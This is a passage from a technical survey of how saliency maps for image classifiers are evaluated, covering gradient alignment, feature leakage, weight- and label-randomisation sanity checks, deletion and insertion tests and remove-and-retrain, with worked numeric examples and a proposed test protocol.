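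The penalty applies equally in every direction, but the training loss counteracts it only along the surface, where the network needs slopes to separate the classes. Srinivas and colleagues found the expected robustness off the surface in networks trained with gradient penalties, with noise and with adversarial examples. Networks with more off-surface robustness had gradients closer to those of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. That comparison measures how realistic a gradient looks, so it is evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness. More robustness isn't always better, because a network with constant output is robust to every attack but has a blank map and can't classify anything.

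A map can lie along the surface without being useful, because replacing one realistic lawn with another also stays on the surface. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true class probabilities, is zero on the distractor. They only hypothesize that robust networks behave similarly. The division may also not exist when there are many varied classes, because the background may then carry information about the label, and even an ideal classifier may respond to it.

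### Whether bright pixels separate the classes

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the common assumption that pixels with large gradients matter most to the prediction, using a measure they call DiffROAR. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the predicted class's gradient and made two new data sets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked ones, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive score means that the top-ranked pixels carry more information about the label than the bottom-ranked ones. A random ranking scores zero on average.

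After standard training, a small fully connected network scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on FashionMNIST. Standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that the dim pixels were more informative than the bright ones. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four data sets, and training against larger changes raised their scores. With 20% of the pixels kept, three further architectures scored roughly −5%, 2% and 1% after standard training and about 15% after adversarial training.

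DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, so Shah and colleagues have to assume that it learns the same features as the original network. They therefore built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the information was. Each image stacks two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a fixed pattern of lines that is unrelated to the label. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

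When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the standard networks' gradients stopped highlighting the other block. They conclude that a gradient marks places where informative features appear in the image being explained and also places where they appear in other images. They call this feature leakage. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also showed feature leakage on the standard networks.

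They also prove that leakage can occur in an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. In a simple version of their data, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are zero. They construct a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and its gradient has the same size at all of the first five positions, whichever one holds the nonzero number.

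A calculation on this data shows why adversarial training helps. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. For an input with a 1 in third place, lowering each number by 0.2 brings the score to zero. Now suppose we ignore values between −0.5 and 0.5:

score = Σ [max(0, xj − 0.5) − max(0, −xj − 0.5)]

where the sum runs over the first five positions. This classifier is also always right on the original data, but an attacker has to change each number by 0.5 to bring its score to zero. Training against changes of 0.35, as Shah and colleagues did, rules out the plain sum and permits the version with thresholds. The gradient of the latter is 1 at the third position and zero elsewhere.

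The cleaner map is worse at predicting some larger changes. If we put −1 in the empty first position, both scores fall to zero and the classes tie. The plain sum's gradient predicts this exactly, while the thresholded score's gradient predicts no effect. So the "leakage" Shah and colleagues describe can be correct information about a change the user wasn't asking about. They acknowledge that sensitivity to such changes seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a reader could easily mistake the highlighted pattern for something the network relied on.

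### When every map is a copy of the image

A stronger version of the alignment idea covers the whole Jacobian. In the ideal classifier from the theory of centroids, every class gradient at a training image x is a multiple of x, so the Jacobian has the form

J = c xᵀ

where c holds one number per class. In *GrokAlign*, Walker and colleagues proved this for piecewise-affine networks that minimise cross-entropy or squared error, with a limit on the size of the Jacobian and no offset at the training points. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues call the property normal alignment and extend the result to other convex losses and to networks with offsets.

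The result follows from using a limited gradient size efficiently. The part of a class gradient perpendicular to x counts toward the size limit but adds nothing to the logit at x. At x = (2, 1), for example, the gradients (2, 1) and (3, −1) both contribute 5 to the logit, but their squared lengths are 5 and 10.

When the local affine formula has no offset, alignment also makes it as robust as possible. The boundary is then a distance ‖x‖ from the image, and the smallest change that reaches it erases the image completely.

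For saliency maps, the consequence is that the choice of output no longer affects the picture. Any map has the form Jᵀv, so

Jᵀv = (c·v) x

With x = (2, 1) and c = (3, −1), the four usual choices give:

| Map | Value | Multiple of the image | After absolute values and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 gradient | (6, 3) | 3 | (1, 0.5) |
| Class 2 gradient | (−2, −1) | −1 | (1, 0.5) |
| Contrast gradient | (8, 4) | 4 | (1, 0.5) |
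| Centroid | (4, 2) | 2 | (1, 0.5) |

Each map gives the exact local slope of its output. However, the maps for different classes differ only in the number that multiplies the input, and the usual processing discards that number. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the maps for "dog", "cat" and "aeroplane" would therefore all show the photograph, lawn included. The maps would also depend on how the data encode brightness, since any pixel coded as zero would get a score of zero.

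A centroid that looks like the photograph is therefore weak evidence about why the network chose a class. If the Jacobian is fully aligned, every other map looks the same, so the resemblance can't explain the choice. If it isn't, the class gradients can differ in ways that help explain the choice, but summing them removes those differences. Comparing contrast gradients for several rival classes, while keeping their signs and sizes, would be more informative.

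Real networks are only partly aligned. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine similarity between the image and the input direction that changes the outputs most. In a network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, alignment fell as they added more rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the digits. In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, alignment rose with network size. Both results fit the theorem's assumption that a network can adjust its loss on each example independently, which is easier for a large network with few examples.

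On BlockMNIST, a fully aligned network would highlight the uninformative lines as strongly as equally bright parts of the digit. The robust networks suppressed those lines, so they were not fully aligned, and their maps were more selective than a copy of the image.

### GrokAlign

Ordinary training cannot directly remove the perpendicular part of a class gradient, because that part doesn't affect the output at the training point. Adding noise to the input makes it affect the output. For very small noise, penalising the resulting change in the outputs is the same as penalising the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. Walker and colleagues call training with this penalty GrokAlign.

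GrokAlign is a training method designed to speed up grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and two rival methods on five small tasks, with ten random starts each. Only GrokAlign gave a statistically significant speed-up on all five. The average time to grokking fell from 2,070 passes through the data to 329 on handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss, and from 2,000 to 101 on a task of deciding whether a sum of bits is odd or even. The digit networks trained on only 1,024 images and started from weights four times the usual size, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary image classifiers.

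These experiments measure learning speed, not the faithfulness of maps. A method that moves the Jacobian towards c xᵀ would also give different classes more similar maps, which would make it harder to tell why the network scored one class above another.

### Training a network to be explained

Other researchers change the training specifically to improve the maps. Bhusal and colleagues add a smoothing block near the start of a convolutional network and then train it adversarially. The block blurs each grid of hidden values, mixes the blurred grids using learned weights, and adds the result to the original values. They compared this network with a standard one and one that had only adversarial training. The results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette were:

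| Data set and measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
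| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

A map is sparser when fewer pixels hold most of the total score. Instability is the largest relative change in the map per unit change in the logits, among nearby inputs with the same predicted class.

On this measure, smoothing only partly reverses the loss of stability from adversarial training, although Bhusal and colleagues describe it as restoring stability. The standard network was still the most stable on both data sets and on FashionMNIST. When the researchers added random noise to the images and compared the maps' structure, the smoothed network was the most stable and the standard network the least.

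They also removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far performance fell, counting a larger fall as more faithful. Smoothing raised the score for plain gradients on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19. For Integrated Gradients, it lowered the adversarially trained network's score from 0.40 to 0.38 on ImageNette and from 0.31 to 0.28 on FashionMNIST. The evidence that smoothing preserves faithfulness is therefore mixed.

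In one study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated, on a five-point scale, how much each map made them trust the classification. The average ratings were 2.02 for the standard network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 for the smoothed one. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible. Yet the standard network was about ten percentage points more accurate on ordinary images in both of the study's data sets. The students' trust followed the clarity of the maps, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about when they distinguished plausibility from faithfulness.

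A clear map of a retrained network doesn't explain the original one. On ImageNette, the standard and smoothed networks must classify at least 29.7% of the test images differently, because their accuracies differ by that much. Even when their predictions match, they may rely on different pixels. For example, a map from a robust replacement can't show why a hospital's standard network flagged a scan.

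If the hospital uses the replacement network to make its decisions, the clear map is the gradient of the network in use. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on the task. On ImageNette, the new network was nearly 30 percentage points less accurate and still failed on most attacked images.

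## Testing whether a map depends on what the network learned

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. It is hard to judge by eye whether a map depends on learning, because an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network, can produce a similar image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that compare maps made with and without the learning.

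### The two tests

The weight test replaces learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues start with the layer that produces the logits and work down to the first layer, recomputing the map for the same image after each step. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained.

In the label test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can do this only by memorising them, so on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If shuffling the diagnoses of a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

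Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in 17 stages on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST.

They compared maps mainly by rank correlation and structural similarity. Rank correlation orders the pixels in each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. Structural similarity compares the average, spread and pattern of scores within small windows. As a chance baseline, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

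Taking absolute values before computing the rank correlation can change it from −1 to 1. Suppose random output weights turn f1 in the running network into −2h1 + h2. The class gradient at (2, 1) changes from (3, 1) to (−2, 1), which reverses the order of the two inputs and gives a rank correlation of −1. The absolute values are (3, 1) and (2, 1), which have a rank correlation of 1.

### Results by method

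| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becoming more disconnected | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | No separate verdict | Changes substantially | None stated |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline stays | Mixed |
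| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changes, but still highlights plausible parts | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | No separate verdict | Fail |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. In one example, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture of a hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate a child's age as for one with random weights.

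Methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation between the original and randomized networks' maps also stayed high for absolute scores, but for signed scores it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues reproduced the visual effect without a network by multiplying an image by each of two unrelated random vectors, and both products still looked like the image.

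SmoothGrad behaved like the gradient in the label test, as expected of the exact gradient of a blurred network. But the paper's summary lists only gradients and Grad-CAM as passing, so the paper doesn't support the claim that SmoothGrad fully passed.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its structural similarity stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed, likely in part because its coarse grid makes maps look alike. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing, so they judged the methods by combining several measures with visual inspection.

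### What this means for centroids

Walker and colleagues cite these tests as showing that current gradient-based methods give "essentially unchanged explanations for both trained and untrained" networks. They contrast these methods with local centroids, which are uninformative for untrained networks. But the cited paper reports that the explanations from the plain gradient, the method closest to a centroid, did change. Those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed unchanged, but these are only two of many gradient-based methods.

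The broader wording resembles the abstract of an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Even in that paper, the plain gradient changed more than any other method tested as the randomisation approached the lower layers. The abstract now has a note that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* supersedes the paper.

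An uninformative centroid on an untrained network does not distinguish centroids from plain gradients. A plain gradient is the exact slope of one logit, and a centroid is the exact slope of the sum of all logits, so each changes whenever its slope changes. If a correctly computed gradient stayed the same after the weights were randomised, that would show that the original and randomised networks have the same slope at that image. The weight test is more informative about guided backpropagation, whose map need not match the slope of any function.

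An untrained centroid can be informative. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one random filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient of that sum is the layer's centroid, and it traces edges. For example, a row of pixels might have brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right, with each unit applying ReLU to twice one pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. Every unit is then active except the one that spans the edge, where the filter gives 2 × 1 − 5 = −3. Away from the ends of the row, the centroid is 1 at every pixel except the two beside the edge, where it is −1 and 2. In deeper random networks, the shattering that Balduzzi and colleagues describe tends to destroy this pattern.

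### Signs and black pixels

In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, replied to the workshop paper's finding of a rank correlation of nearly 1 between Integrated Gradients maps of trained and randomised digit networks. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the network does, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. These shared zeros are enough to make the rank correlation high. If 80% of the scores are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the correlation is about 0.98.

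Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits. Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation of absolute scores to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. The remaining correlation came from the image itself, because each score includes the pixel's brightness as a factor. Multiplying digits by unrelated random vectors gave a similar correlation of 0.42. Keeping the signs of the scores brought the correlation to zero. In colour-coded maps, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative.

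They also noticed that the total of the scores shrank towards zero as the layers became random, and that rescaling each picture hid this second change.

Integrated Gradients depends on the weights, but the usual absolute-value picture hides much of that dependence. Sundararajan and Taly didn't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the pictures, not the numbers. The failure Adebayo and colleagues described is real for someone who sees only a rescaled map of absolute values.

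### When the right answer is the same before and after training

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the task confounds the weight test, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare maps. For example, if an image contains only a digit on a black background, a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because nothing else is there. The two networks' maps could then be similar and both be correct.

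They designed tasks to separate the two. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete. In a second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a chosen group of five classes determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy on the pairs.

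Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on these tasks. On the paired photographs, the random network's map covered both halves, while the trained network's covered only the relevant half. The plain gradient's maps differed in the same way. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because both pass when the task is suitable.

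Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but a clear example is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The examples also fit Nie and colleagues' finding that training changes which patches of an image get through the backward pass. But on an ordinary photograph, where the object fills the frame, a user still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

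### Noise scores well, and top layers come last

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noted that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on the weight test but beat plain gradients at finding patches whose blurring lowered the network's prediction. They traced this conflict to two weaknesses in the weight test.

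One is the similarity measure. For windows A and B at the same place in two maps, structural similarity is

[(2μAμB + C1)/(μA² + μB² + C1)] × [(2σAB + C2)/(σA² + σB² + C2)]

where the μ's are average scores, the σ²'s are variances, σAB is the covariance, and C1 and C2 are small constants. If the two patterns are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A map of random noise, which says nothing about any network, therefore gets an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks already resemble noise, so a low similarity after randomisation may reflect noise in both maps as well as a real dependence on the weights. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

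The order in which layers are randomised also matters. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and if their output doesn't depend on a patch of lake or grass, the output of the random layers above can't depend on it either. A faithful map should leave that patch dark before and after randomisation. Units with high activity also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into another unit through random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the less active group has only about a 3% chance of contributing as much.

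Binder and colleagues randomised all the layers above the 12th in VGG-16. LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish. A map of the 12th layer's summed activity, which didn't depend on any class, highlighted many of the same things. This supports the suspicion that a centroid map, which also comes from a sum, can trace objects without explaining the network's decision.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with their original values, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. A saliency map that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented what the network computed.

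They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but say the score should be used only to decide whether a method passes, never to rank the methods that pass. The conflict with the blurring test doesn't by itself show that guided backpropagation is faithful. A method can find patches that matter to the prediction just by finding objects, and a partial copy of the image will also find objects.

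### Revised versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the randomisation test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth version averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of the image, then compares that average with the randomised network's. It also randomises the layers from the first upwards.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging raised the structural similarity most for the gradient and SmoothGrad and barely changed it for guided backpropagation. Some of the gradient's advantage in the original test had therefore come from noise, but an advantage remained after averaging. The largest gap between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

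Averaging can make the maps of a trained and an untrained network more alike, so a fair randomisation test of a local centroid compares it with SmoothGrad using identical noise, rather than with a plain gradient.

The Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts each map's scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

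(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

A positive result means that the scores became more evenly spread over the bins, as the researchers expect when a network loses its information. None of the ten methods did best in all four combinations of network and data.

The histogram ignores position. If randomisation moved every bright pixel from a dog to the lawn without changing the scores, the result would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map. The entropy of a map that is already noisy before randomisation also can't rise much. The Efficient version avoids rewarding noise, but it no longer tests whether the map changed.

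Researchers use both old and new procedures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises layers starting with the deepest and reports absolute rank correlations, as in the 2018 procedure. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs the test from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time.

### Passing by making classes compete

A method can also pass because someone designed it to. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that multiplying gradients by the input gave maps that highlighted many of the same pixels for different classes. So their method computes a map for every class and sets a pixel's score for the chosen class to zero unless it is positive and the highest of all the classes, or negative and the lowest.

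For the network in the running example, gradient times input at (2, 1) is (6, 1) for class 1 and (−6, 1) for class 2. Class 1 has the higher value for x1, and the two classes tie on x2, which can't affect the decision. Gupta and Arora's prose description of their method would remove x2, but their algorithm as written keeps tied inputs, so it would keep x2.

On VGG-19, the competitive map went almost blank as soon as the output layer was randomized, while the ordinary map still showed a bird. When a network was trained on shuffled digit labels, the competitive map no longer showed the digit. Applying the same competition to LRP maps removed much but not all of the bird.

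The map goes mostly blank because, with k classes and random slopes, each class is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora therefore put the chance of a pixel going blank at 1 − 1/k. But a pixel is also kept if the class being mapped has the lowest negative score there, which nearly doubles the chance of keeping it, so about 2/k of the pixels should remain, or 20% with ten classes and 0.2% with 1,000.

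They argue that competition still leaves something in a trained network's map because a high logit requires the gradient and the input to be correlated, which gives the predicted class an advantage over its rivals at many pixels. In simulations with two classes, a substantial part of the chosen class's total remained after the competition.

The method passes the test mainly by deleting pixels when no class stands out. The remaining scores are the same as in the ordinary map, so passing doesn't make them more accurate. Competition also doesn't protect against the softmax shift. Adding −4x1 to both logits leaves every probability unchanged, but gradient times input at (2, 1) becomes (−2, 1) for class 1 and (−14, 1) for class 2. Class 1's score for x1 is now negative but not the lowest, so the rule deletes x1, the only input that affects the decision. The contrast gradient stays at (6, 0) and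 needs one backward pass instead of one per class.

### A protocol for comparing centroids with gradients

No published test has put centroids and class gradients through the same randomisation. The criticisms above suggest how to do it.

1. Compute the class gradient, the contrast gradient and the centroid from the logits, keeping the signs. Make a second set averaged over the same noisy copies of each image. Fix the class and its rival from the original network's prediction.
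2. Include guided backpropagation, which should barely change on ordinary photographs, and random noise, which should change completely. If the measurements don't separate these two, they can't say much about centroids.
3. Randomise the whole network, including the stored averages in its normalisation layers, and repeat with several random draws. For results layer by layer, start from the first layer. Report how much the logits change as well as the maps.
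4. Train several networks on real labels and several on shuffled ones. Use the similarity between two networks trained on real labels as the baseline. Ye and Farnia found little similarity between the plain gradient maps of two properly trained networks, so a low figure after shuffling would mean little by itself.
5. Divide each map by its root mean square, as Binder and colleagues do, instead of stretching it to a fixed range. Report signed and absolute rank correlations separately. Recompute the averaged maps with fresh noise to see how far chance alone lowers the similarity.
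6. Add a task where the answer is known, such as Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, and check whether each map drops the irrelevant half.

One more experiment, which freezes the hidden layers and trains only the output layer, should separate centroids from contrast gradients. It uses plain gradient descent from the same starting weights, once on real labels and once on shuffled ones. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, training doesn't change the sum of the weights leaving each hidden unit, so the two networks have identical centroids at every input. In the running example, the output weights for h1 might be 3 and −3 after training on real labels, and −1 and 1 after training on shuffled labels. The contrast gradient at (2, 1) would then be (6, 0) with real labels and (−2, 0) with shuffled ones, but the centroid would be (0, 2) in both networks. The centroid would therefore fail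 this version of the label test, even if it looked informative on a fully trained network.

Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on training in some way. For example, a method could display the output of an edge detector when the network's highest class probability is above 0.5, and random noise otherwise. A well-trained classifier is usually confident, so its maps would usually show edges. An untrained one gives each of 1,000 classes a probability near 0.001, so its maps would show noise. The method would easily pass the test, although its maps don't depend on which edges the network uses.

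## Testing a map by changing the input

Changing the parts of the input that a map ranks highest, then running the network again to see how its output changes, is a more direct check than randomising the network's weights.

### Deletion and insertion

The two most common tests come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a paper that also introduced a saliency method based on random masks. The deletion test has four steps:

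1. Run the network on the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to zero and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels that the prediction depends on highest, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of rank, so a good map gives a large area. On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE maps averaged 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

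The running network has two inputs, so each curve has three points. At (2, 1), the class gradient (3, 1) and the contrast gradient (6, 0) both rank x1 first, while the centroid (0, 2) ranks x2 first. With zero as the replacement in both tests, the results are:

| Ranked first | Probability of class 1 during deletion | Area | Probability of class 1 during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (class and contrast gradients) | 0.998, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5, 0.998, 0.998 | 0.87 |
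| x2 (centroid) | 0.998, 0.998, 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.998 | 0.62 |

Setting x1 to 0 switches off h1 and leaves the classes tied. Setting x2 to 0 lowers both logits by 1, so the decision stays the same. Both tests therefore favour the maps that rank x1 first.

The tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't distinguish the class gradient from the contrast gradient, although only the contrast gradient gives x2 a score of zero. But they can detect when a softmax shift has distorted the class gradient. For example, the earlier shift of −3x1 changes the class gradient to (0, 1) and raises its deletion area from 0.62 to 0.87.

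### Choices that change the result

One choice is which output to track. If we record f1 instead of the probability, setting x1 to 0 lowers it by 3 and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 1. If we record f1 + f2, setting x1 to 0 has no effect and setting x2 to 0 lowers the sum by 2. The centroid is the gradient of this sum, and by this measure its ranking is the best possible.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) instead records how often the predicted class flips. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.998 to 0.51 doesn't count, but a further fall to 0.49 does. This measure also reverses the scale. A larger deletion area is better because removing important words should cause many flips.

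The choice of replacement value can reverse a test's result. Suppose x1 averages 3 in the data, and the tester replaces each input with its average. Replacing x1 at (2, 1) now raises the probability of class 1 from 0.998 to almost 1, while replacing x2 still has no effect. The centroid's deletion area is smaller by about 0.001. Neither curve falls, a sign that this replacement doesn't remove the evidence for class 1.

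Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred image, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch restored on a blank canvas for a balloon. They blanked out pixels in the deletion test instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using replacements that included constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings varied widely with the replacement. They show that this happens even for linear models, where zeroing the inputs favours gradient times input and adding noise favours the plain gradient. The reason can be seen with the two investments from the first section, where the first matters more if each falls to zero and the second matters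 more if each changes by the same amount.

A test can use the same baseline as the method it evaluates. Integrated Gradients usually starts from black, so *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) avoids this overlap by replacing pixels with the average colour of the data set.

The result also depends on the size of the removed patches. Removing a single pixel takes away little information, because its neighbours look much the same. Removing a larger patch takes away more, but the tester then has to combine the scores of the pixels in it, and positive and negative scores can cancel.

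Altered images may also be unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues used the network's hidden values to measure how far each altered image was from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion rankings were more stable across replacements, but they partly reflect how quickly each map brings the altered images close to the training data.

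Filling the gaps with realistic content creates a different problem, because it can put back the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an inpainting program will replace the snow with more snow.

### A test on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Their network, a vision transformer, classified each scan as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Three of the replacements painted over patches with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, left the patches out of the transformer's calculations, so nothing had to stand in for them. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

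| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from every layer with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of a random ranking. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think such unnatural images hid the differences between methods.

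They also made a class-free version of each gradient method by averaging its maps over the three classes. With attention masking, removing the class information worsened the results of the two best methods, raising the deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM, close to the random ranking's 0.512, and from 0.336 to 0.409 for Gradient Attention Rollout. It lowered the area slightly for Grad-SAM, from 0.412 to 0.403.

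This result is relevant to centroids, which are also class-free, but doesn't test them. The class-free maps used absolute gradients, whereas a centroid adds signed slopes that can cancel. The change to absolute values may itself explain part of the difference. The network also classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

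### Removing pixels and retraining

A fall in probability after deletion may mean that the missing pixels mattered, or only that the network has never seen images with pixels removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these two explanations by retraining. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), replaces between 10% and 90% of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A ranking scores better if the new network's accuracy falls further.

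They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting on three data sets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). When a random 90% of ImageNet pixels were removed, the original network's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike the network's training data, not because information was missing.

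Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than random removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients. The local centroids of Walker and colleagues average signed gradients, as SmoothGrad does, so these results give no reason to expect the averaging alone to help them on ROAR.

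The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one under study. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a data set. Retraining changed the result in Hooker and colleagues' own check of the method, which used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they began removing the informative features. They took this as support for retraining.

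But their original model did rely on the "uninformative" features. All 16 features shared a common source of noise, and a least-squares model can use a feature that contains only noise to subtract that noise from the others. Suppose a label depends on z, the noise is n, and the inputs are

u = z + n
v = z + 2n
w = n

A model that computes u − w recovers z exactly. Setting w to zero ruins its predictions, but a retrained model could recover z from 2u − v instead. ROAR would therefore give a poor score to a map that highlights w, even though the map correctly describes the original model.

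### Holes that reveal the class

Srinivas and Fleuret noted that retraining also lets a network learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but the position of the hole still shows which side it was on, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score.

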